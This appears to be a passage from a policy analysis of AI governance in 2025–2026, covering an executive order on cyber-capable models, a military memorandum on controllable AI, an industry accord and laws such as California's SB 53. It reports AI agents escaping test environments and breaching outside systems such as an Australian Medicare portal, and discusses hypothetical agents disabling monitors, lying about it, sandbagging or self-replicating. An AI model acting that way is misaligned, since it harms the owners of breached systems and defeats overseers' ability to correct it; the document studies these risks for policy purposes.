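The June order was partly a response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in existing code that a malicious user might have used it to break into sensitive systems. Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Anthropic and the administration first tried to restrict access to Mythos. AI experts soon realised that other companies, some of them Chinese, already had similar models or would soon have them. Restricting one model could then only delay the threat, so officials turned to defence.

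Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about hardening computer systems. For example, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 3 is about the AI models that find the flaws. It introduces the term "covered frontier model" but leaves officials to define it. They had until 1 August to develop a classified way to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold. The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director and others.

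Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early so that they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

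The period lasts at most thirty days and ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. An electricity company could use the model to find holes in its own software before attackers had anything as good. The "covered" label therefore partly marks a model as useful, which the 2023 category never did.

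Klare describes the arrangement as an independent review that allows developers to repair flaws in time. Officials may well use it that way, but the order provides only for "access". It does not specify what they should test during the 30 days or what should happen if they find a problem, and under section 3(c) the section cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
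|---|---|---|
| What puts a model in the category | Size, generality and strong performance at seriously risky tasks | Cyber capabilities |
| Dangers named as examples | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyber only |
| Can a developer read the test? | Yes | Only what officials choose to share |
| What follows for the developer | Compulsory reporting, above a threshold of computing power | Optional access for the government |

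Unlike the 2023 computing threshold, the 2026 category depends on what a model can do, which is a clear advantage. But it covers only cybersecurity, one of three dangers. It omits both evasion of human control and biological weapons, and nobody thinks the administration had stopped worrying about biological weapons. The definition is therefore poor evidence that officials rejected loss of control in particular as a concern. They were writing an order about cybersecurity, and biological testing remained with CAISI, whose agreements with developers cover national security more broadly.

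Hacking skill would also help a model escape a test environment, so the NSA's benchmark may identify many of the models able to do so. However, the order does not assign anyone to find out whether those models would try.

The order's provisions on crime have a similar limit. In section 4, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, including people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully. The main computer-crime statute on his list mostly covers people who act knowingly or intentionally, so it fits a criminal who sends an agent into a bank's network much better than an operator who finds out later that an agent went there by itself.

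The Congressional Research Service noted that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order came with no new money and left unclear who would do the technical work of benchmarking. Companies may have felt less free to decline than the word "voluntary" suggests, however. The same analysis mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, so a developer that turned down a review would know that officials had other ways to act.

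### The unpublished framework

The government and developers agreed on the review framework in August 2026, but the White House did not publish it. On 9 September a group of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish it. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), welcomed the administration's efforts but objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. Nolan reported that smaller AI companies were also unhappy about the secrecy. Without seeing the rules, a small developer can't tell whether its next model will count as covered or what it would have to hand over.

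Almost everything publicly known about the framework's scope comes from the order: it is voluntary, it concerns cyber capabilities, and it gives the government at most 30 days. Officials and companies may have agreed to more. The Congressional Research Service expected that participating companies might face probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results, which can include tests of whether a model deceives its overseers. But there is no public sign that the framework calls for such tests.

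There is good reason to classify the benchmark. A published set of hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. Those concerns don't apply to the framework, which is a procedure. Publishing the types of risk that officials consider would reveal little.

### "Controllable" AI for the military

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which requires the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defined each of the four terms:

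- A *reliable* system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- A *robust* one keeps up its performance in a variety of circumstances, including some it was not meant for.
- If a system is *steerable*, people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives they give it.
- If it is *controllable*, people can monitor what it does and "take corrective action as needed".

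Suppose the army tells a logistics agent to cut fuel costs, and it starts cancelling deliveries to remote bases. If the agent were steerable enough, the army could have made it prioritize supplying the bases over saving money. If it is controllable, an officer can see the cancellations, reverse them and stop the agent. Loss of control means the officer can't do these things. The controllability requirement is therefore nearly a ban on loss of control. It goes further than the AI Action Plan, which recommended research on control but did not require any system to be controllable.

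However, it applies only to the government's own tools. It doesn't cover a bank's coding agent, or a model that a company is still testing internally, unless an agency adopts that model. The White House's reason was also practical rather than precautionary, because a commander can't fight using a system that may not follow orders.

The memorandum has force, which most of the other texts lack. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that the memorandum brings testing in-house and makes assurance a contract term, whereas Biden had routed voluntary tests of frontier models through NIST. The same analysis calls the standard "precise". The definitions are clear enough, but they don't specify how quickly an operator must be able to correct a system, or how often a correction may fail. Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October,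 to submit standard testing methods for review, and some of those methods may remain classified.

"Control" has a second meaning in NSPM-11. Agencies must make sure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify a system that American forces depend on. This requirement seems to come from a February 2026 dispute that Klare describes. Anthropic had insisted in contract talks that the Pentagon not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set rules for its use of AI, and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

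The two meanings can conflict. A developer's ability to switch off its model remotely is a safeguard if the model misbehaves, and the developer may well notice the problem first because it sees how the same model behaves for other customers. Under the memorandum, the developer could warn the military but should not be able to shut the model off itself, which leaves only the military operators to stop the system.

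The section on definitions also includes "AI incident response", which covers "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", intentional or not. An agent that exceeds its orders without slowing down or losing data does not fit that definition well.

### Agents that reached outside systems

Most of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 started as tests. A developer gives a model a task and watches what it does in an environment that is supposed to have no route to the outside world, but sometimes the environment has one. Anthropic's four cases and the breach by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 followed this pattern.

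The most diplomatically damaging incident came in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Tom's Hardware) also mentions a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as one of the events that made AI safety a subject for the White House.

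It is hard to judge how much these incidents reveal about the models. An agent doing a hacking exercise might attack a real company because it believes the company is part of the exercise. That agent is following its instructions in the wrong place, and a better-sealed environment would fix the problem. An agent that knows it has left the exercise and carries on is more serious. The two cases would look much the same to the victim, and telling them apart requires a close reading of the agent's transcripts. In both cases the agent acted outside human direction. A developer can usually end a test once it notices what is happening, but developers did not always notice in time.

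People also made mistakes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had some of the information it needed but lacked a way to make its executives act on it.

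### What the six companies promised

Trump published the accord, which is one page of text and one page of signatures, on his social network. It was released as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The first name could mislead readers who know the research literature, where superintelligence means AI far more capable than people and is the subject of much of the writing on loss of control. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that Trump's term covers AI in general, and according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he signed an order adopting the term the same day.

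The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, did not sign.

The first of the accord's four points, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), contains the passage most relevant to loss of control. Under this point, companies should have internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of what they build, during training and after release, "around areas like" cyber, biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

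The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, the same risks that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed for CAISI in June 2025, in the same order. It adds two things to his list.

One is alignment, which usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. On a broad reading, monitoring alignment would include checking whether a model deceives the people supervising it. But the companies are to monitor alignment "around" certain areas, and alignment around chemical threats might only mean that a model refuses to help make nerve gas. The word "like" leaves the list of areas open, so a company could choose either reading.

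The other addition is the clause on unintended access. Like the third criterion of 2023, it doesn't specify whose intentions count. If a customer has a model break into a competitor's network, the customer intended the access but the developer did not. If an agent breaks into a server to fetch a file it needs for an innocent task, nobody intended the access. The natural reading covers both cases, so the ambiguity doesn't matter here. The clause therefore passes the test of applying to a model that acts against its operators' wishes when no user means harm.

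The wording on unintended access is also stronger. Companies are to "monitor" their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but to "ensure" that unintended access doesn't happen. No company can fully guarantee that. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tests, each with a one-in-a-million chance of ending in an escape. The chance that none of them does is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%.

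### Four layers of checks

The internal controls are the first layer. The second is an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes whatever goes wrong. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with the problems they identify.

A developer that tests its agents offline might have two controls, a block on internet connections and an alarm for any attempt to make one. The internal team might have an agent try to connect every week to see whether the alarm goes off. The auditor would repeat some of those trials and search the records for alarms that nobody answered. If it found a dozen, the board committee would want to know why. If the account of ignored warnings at OpenAI is correct, this arrangement would have been of some use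 there, because a warning could have reached directors without the approval of the executives who dismissed it.

Auditors judge whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", so a company with weak controls can pass. If its only control is that an engineer reads the logs every Friday, it passes as long as the engineer does so. None of the four layers requires a company to publish an audit or to tell the government, or the owner of a breached system, about an incident, so Australia might still have waited until September under the accord as it stands.

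Minimum standards could fix the first of these problems. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before a common standard exists, and until then they can only hold each company to its own standards.

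### A promise without legal force

The accord creates no new legal duties. It sets out what companies "should" do, though some press reports describe it as mandating the four layers. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, as Mascellino reports, and agreed to meet regularly to work on standards in the meantime.

Trump compared the document to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu reports that his adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

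Supporters of self-regulation were fairly pleased. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework "in many ways a positive step" but said it left questions about frontier AI unanswered. The best argument for self-regulation is probably that nobody yet knows which controls work on capable agents. A company can change its controls in a week, while a regulation written in 2026 might require the wrong ones for years.

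The case against the accord is that the companies compete with one another. A developer whose auditor finds a serious fault a week before a big release has to choose between keeping its promise and going ahead, and the accord sets no fixed penalty for going ahead. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Microsoft, which is outside the accord, went further in December and called for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It may have commercial reasons for wanting the whole industry regulated, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because outsiders can't check whether a developer has kept its promise if they never see the audit.

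### Loss of control by another name, or more cybersecurity?

The accord does not mention any incident, so the evidence that the incidents led to its clause on unintended access is circumstantial, though fairly strong. The clause describes what had just happened at three of the signatories. Meta's case was in the news in early August, another Anthropic case followed on about 10 September, and the signing came less than three weeks later. The clause was also added to a list that the administration had otherwise used unchanged for over a year. Both Mascellino and Basu present the accord as following from the failures, although neither quotes anyone who drafted it.

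The case is weaker for the June texts. Klare cites rogue behaviour by advanced models as one reason the administration rethought its approach, but he gives no example, and neither the order nor the memorandum mentions such behaviour. Mythos and the quarrel with Anthropic explain most of what the two documents contain.

By September, people close to the subject were using the phrase "loss of control". According to Free Press Journal, the White House summit followed suggestions from technology executives to slow down frontier AI "or risk losing control". Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) refers to "the loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" and counts them among "once-hypothetical risks" that have become concrete. If those incidents were losses of control, the signatories' September promise to prevent more of them brought the subject back under another name.

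The opposing view is that the accord only extends cybersecurity to a new kind of intruder. The harm it describes is unauthorised access to computers, which governments have been fighting for decades. Its remedies of sealed test environments, limited permissions and good logs are also familiar. The four layers omit much of what makes loss of control a distinct worry, including deception, self-replication and resistance to being switched off. A model that lied to its developer about its own work, but accessed only the systems it was allowed to, would not breach the clause on access. Its lying would fall under the monitoring of alignment if the company read "alignment" broadly.

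Writing in July about the June order, the Congressional Research Service saw federal policy moving from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from external threats like cyberattacks. The clause on unintended access doesn't fit this description of security, because it protects other people's systems from the AI, and the threat comes from inside the developer's own laboratory. The damage falls under cybersecurity, but the cause is a model doing something that nobody directed it to do. The government had not asked anyone to prevent that in commercial models since Trump replaced Biden's memorandum, and may not have clearly done so before.

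On balance, part of loss of control did return. The concern about agents overstepping came back, by now with real victims, but the concern the 2023 order had named, models deceiving their overseers, did not. How much further the accord goes depends on the standards due in January. If they require companies to check whether a model hides its actions or interferes with being stopped, the rest will have returned through the word "alignment". If they cover only network isolation and access logs, the sceptics who see the accord as just another cybersecurity measure will have been mostly right.

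## Where loss of control stayed a named risk

The September 2026 accord covers agents that overstep their limits, but it doesn't use the phrase "loss of control". Others outside the executive branch, including foreign governments, California's legislature and two US senators, had used that phrase or something close to it for years. Most of them were reading the same research as NIST and the White House. The federal government had also joined three international statements on the subject while Biden was president.

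### Three statements that the United States joined

The G7 group of rich democracies announced a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (VentureBeat, *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*). The Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2023) includes the G7 leaders' statement welcoming it. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* states that developers should pay attention during testing to weapons, hacking, the use of tools, and the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". Seven companies had accepted almost the same list, in the same order, at the White House that July. The G7 added the item on training other models, and a year after the code was announced, Biden's national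 security memorandum directed AISI to test for something similar.

The G7 code does not mention deception or evading oversight. It is voluntary, and the G7 promised only to work on ways to check whether companies follow it.

Two days later, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It says that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The contrast with misuse makes it fairly clear that the second risk comes from the model. The UK Government's earlier *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was blunter, listing "misuse, loss of control and societal harms" as the subjects of the summit.

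The declaration imposes no duties. Governments resolved to understand the risks and act "as appropriate", and they encouraged developers to be open about their plans for preventing misuse and control issues. Both risks worried them most in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The 2026 accord ties alignment monitoring to much the same fields. In both texts, control seems to matter mainly because of what an uncontrolled model might do in those fields.

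Ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific in a statement of 22 May 2024, which the Australian Government published with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The United States joined the statement, but China did not. The ministers' first example of an ability that could pose severe risks was helping non-state actors get chemical or biological weapons. Their second was a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether through getting around safeguards, manipulation and deception, or copying and adapting itself without human approval. They did not include cyberattacks as an example.

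Under this wording, the model itself does the evading, and its propensity to evade counts as well as its ability. Biden's order had left both points open seven months earlier. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit of February 2025. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this the first agreement of its kind, but the agreement did not oblige any country to produce a threshold, and the United States did not sign the joint statement in Paris.

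NIST released the Generative AI Profile 65 days after the Seoul statement. The ministers had noted the same interim scientific report that NIST partly used to group risks. They wanted more data on highly capable agents, but in the same sentence they acknowledged the need to prevent misaligned models. NIST faced the same gap in the data and left the risk out. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since a minister can promise to look for a threshold while NIST has to tell companies what to do now. Still, the US government's July guidance didn't mention evasion of oversight, which the government had called a potentially severe risk in May.

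### California's law

California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the copy that AGORA published as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is the closest thing in American law to the third criterion. A risk counts if it is foreseeable and material, and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

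- giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user."

In the last item the model is plainly what evades control. The second item also covers part of what Biden's memorandum called system autonomy.

The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment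 of risks from internal use. Most of the federal documents have no such requirements for internal use.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

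Those conditions would exclude many of the incidents of 2026. An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, apparently without hurting anyone, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agent had also deceived the company in a way that suggested a higher risk of catastrophe. If a coding agent switched off a monitor and told its developer that the monitor was running, that would be the relevant kind of deception, but the developer would be the first to judge whether it signaled a higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

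Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether rules centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk. The criticism is fair, since a company largely sets its own thresholds and can set them too high. But unlike the White House accord, the law provides civil penalties and forbids companies to make materially false statements about these risks.

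California's Office of Emergency Services may also accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A federal standard that covered cyberattacks and weapons but omitted deception would probably not qualify.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, the same month as Trump's AI Action Plan. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists loss of control as one of four "specified systemic risks", along with CBRN weapons, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It includes among the ways loss of control might arise deception, self-replication, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, and models that build other models by themselves.

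The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. In a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Commission said the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and gave loss of control as an example. CSET points out that a provider that uses the Code must always assess the four specified risks, even if it thinks one of them far-fetched.

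A company developing a new agent would go through several steps for loss of control:

1. It writes scenarios of how people might lose control of the agent.
2. It tests the agent's capabilities and propensities, taking steps to stop the agent from deceiving the testers, for example by underperforming on purpose.
3. It defines measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the agent has not yet reached.
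4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the agent again before going ahead. It may have to withhold the agent or withdraw it from sale.

In a hypothetical case, a company might set a tier that an agent reaches if it can disable a monitor unnoticed in 5% of attempts. If its agent succeeded in 4%, the company could not declare it safe on that result alone, because the margin has to allow for tests that understate what the agent can do. AISI's misuse guidance lacks the precaution in step 2, and the AI Action Plan lacks the decision in step 4.

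The Code also treats missing evidence in nearly the opposite way to NIST's Profile, where the rule was to leave out speculative risks until evidence appeared. Under the Code's seventh recital, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment" of a risk. They should therefore consider where current trends in AI research and adoption are heading.

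The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's worry about weak arguments over thresholds also applies to a precautionary approach, because a company could choose a test that its model is sure to pass. To address this, the Code requires independent outside evaluators in most cases, which helps if enough qualified ones exist.

These rules apply to American companies. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American and Californian threshold. But the Code's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations, and their examples of covered models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A large American developer that sells in Europe therefore has to assess loss of control even if federal guidance omits it.

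### The UK institute and the international report

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick renamed the American one, but the institute kept publishing research on loss of control. In April 2025 its researchers released RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining model weights and computing power and staying in place on a new machine. They concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, but could already do many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. That summer the institute also started a fund for alignment research.

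The UK institute had no more legal power than CAISI, but the British government wanted the work done and paid for people who could do it. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter said the institute "does not even have regulation to enforce", but praised it for using higher pay and faster hiring to recruit experts from leading AI companies. A government institute can therefore publish tests for this risk even with "security" in its name and no legal authority.

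The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, is also not binding. It expresses no more alarm about existing systems than NTIA did in its 2024 footnote, but it still gives loss of control its own section, with the evidence and the disagreements among experts. That makes it easier for governments to tell if that judgement about existing systems stops being true.

### Two proposals in Congress

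In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework for federal oversight of extreme risks from AI. They listed biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, but not loss of control. The dangers they described came from people, such as terrorists or hostile states, getting help from a model.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went much further on 29 September 2025, the day California enacted SB 53. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would have the Department of Energy run classified tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of the following:

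- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- changes operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond the scope they intended;
- pursues goals different from those they intended;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

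The definition is so broad that many ordinary malfunctions would count as losses of control. A chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French meets the first condition, because it has behaved contrary to its instructions. Only the last condition mentions harm, and none requires that people be unable to correct the system. A test programme that applied the definition literally would find losses of control in every model, which would make it harder to pick out the dangerous ones.

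A separate, more useful definition covers "scheming behavior", which means that a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. The third criterion in Executive Order 14110 probably had a similar meaning. Within 360 days, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that includes an analysis of scheming, self-replication, autonomous decisions and automated AI development.

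Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that refused, or released a model without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day. But a developer could release its model even if the results were poor. The tests would inform the developer and Congress, and Congress would then have to decide whether to regulate. The loose definition is therefore less harmful than it would be in a licensing law, because no company would lose the right to sell a model that replied in the wrong language during a test.

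The bill had made little progress a year later. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists the bill's latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that the two sponsors pressed for a vote in September 2026, writing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about what such agents could do. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election.

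On 14 September Trump wrote on his social network that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and complained that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. Fifteen days later he signed the accord, which includes a clause on unintended access. He may have seen no conflict, since an agent that breaks into a server is very different from one that takes over the world. But the post helps explain why the accord describes a specific kind of intrusion and avoids the broader term.

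The incidents of 2026 also produced several competing proposals:

- Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into a major repository of code, as Rep. Ted Lieu's office recounts in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
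- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced development until Congress sets safety rules. MeriTalk describes the target as machines that humans cannot control.
- Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws, which could include SB 53.
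- Hawley announced plans for a further bill, on companies' liability for attacks by their agents, at a hearing the day after the accord, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports.

None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026. Bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The Senate draft matters most for loss of control because it could replace a state law that names the risk with a federal one that might not.

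### What different authors did with the same evidence

The table compares the extreme risks that each text lists.

| Text | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, October 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Self-replication only | Voluntary |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Biotechnology in general | Yes | Yes | Political statement |
| Senators' framework, April 2024 | Biological, chemical, nuclear | Yes | No | Proposal |
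| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Biological, chemical | No | Yes | Political statement |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Voluntary, but supports a binding law |
| SB 53, September 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Binding state law |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Weaponisation by adversaries | As a threat to infrastructure | Yes | Not enacted |

Lack of evidence can't fully explain the federal omissions. The evidence grew over time, so a fair comparison has to match texts by date. NIST wrote the Profile a year before the EU and California finished their texts, and could not have used research from 2025. But the Seoul ministers didn't have that research either, and the Commission published its Code within weeks of both Lutnick's statement on "demonstrable risks" and the AI Action Plan.

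The senators' framework also listed only weapons and cyberattacks, though its four sponsors came from both sides of the Senate and had no part in NIST's decisions. Leaving out loss of control was evidently a common judgement in Washington in early 2024, so NIST's omission shouldn't be attributed to a motive peculiar to NIST. Party doesn't explain much either, since Biden's officials left the risk out of guidance and the bill that defines it most fully has a Republican sponsor.

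The documents' legal purposes explain more. Signing a statement about a remote danger commits a minister to almost nothing. SB 53 and the EU's rules apply to a few very large companies, which can afford to assess an unlikely catastrophe, whereas NIST was also writing for hospitals and banks. The Bureau of Industry and Security had to justify its questions under a statute about national defence. But legal purpose explains CAISI's case poorly. Like the UK institute, CAISI had the job of testing frontier models with the developers' consent. The UK institute published tests of self-replication, while Lutnick's list left autonomy out.

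The remaining difference is how much uncertainty each author would accept before naming a risk. The EU's drafters told companies to extrapolate from trends. California's legislators asked for a risk that was foreseeable and material, which is stricter but doesn't require that anything has already gone wrong. NIST and Lutnick wanted evidence first. Officials can reasonably disagree about where to set that standard, but NIST and Lutnick both kept biological weapons on their lists, though the evidence for that risk in 2024 was about as thin, so they do not seem to have applied the same standard to every risk.
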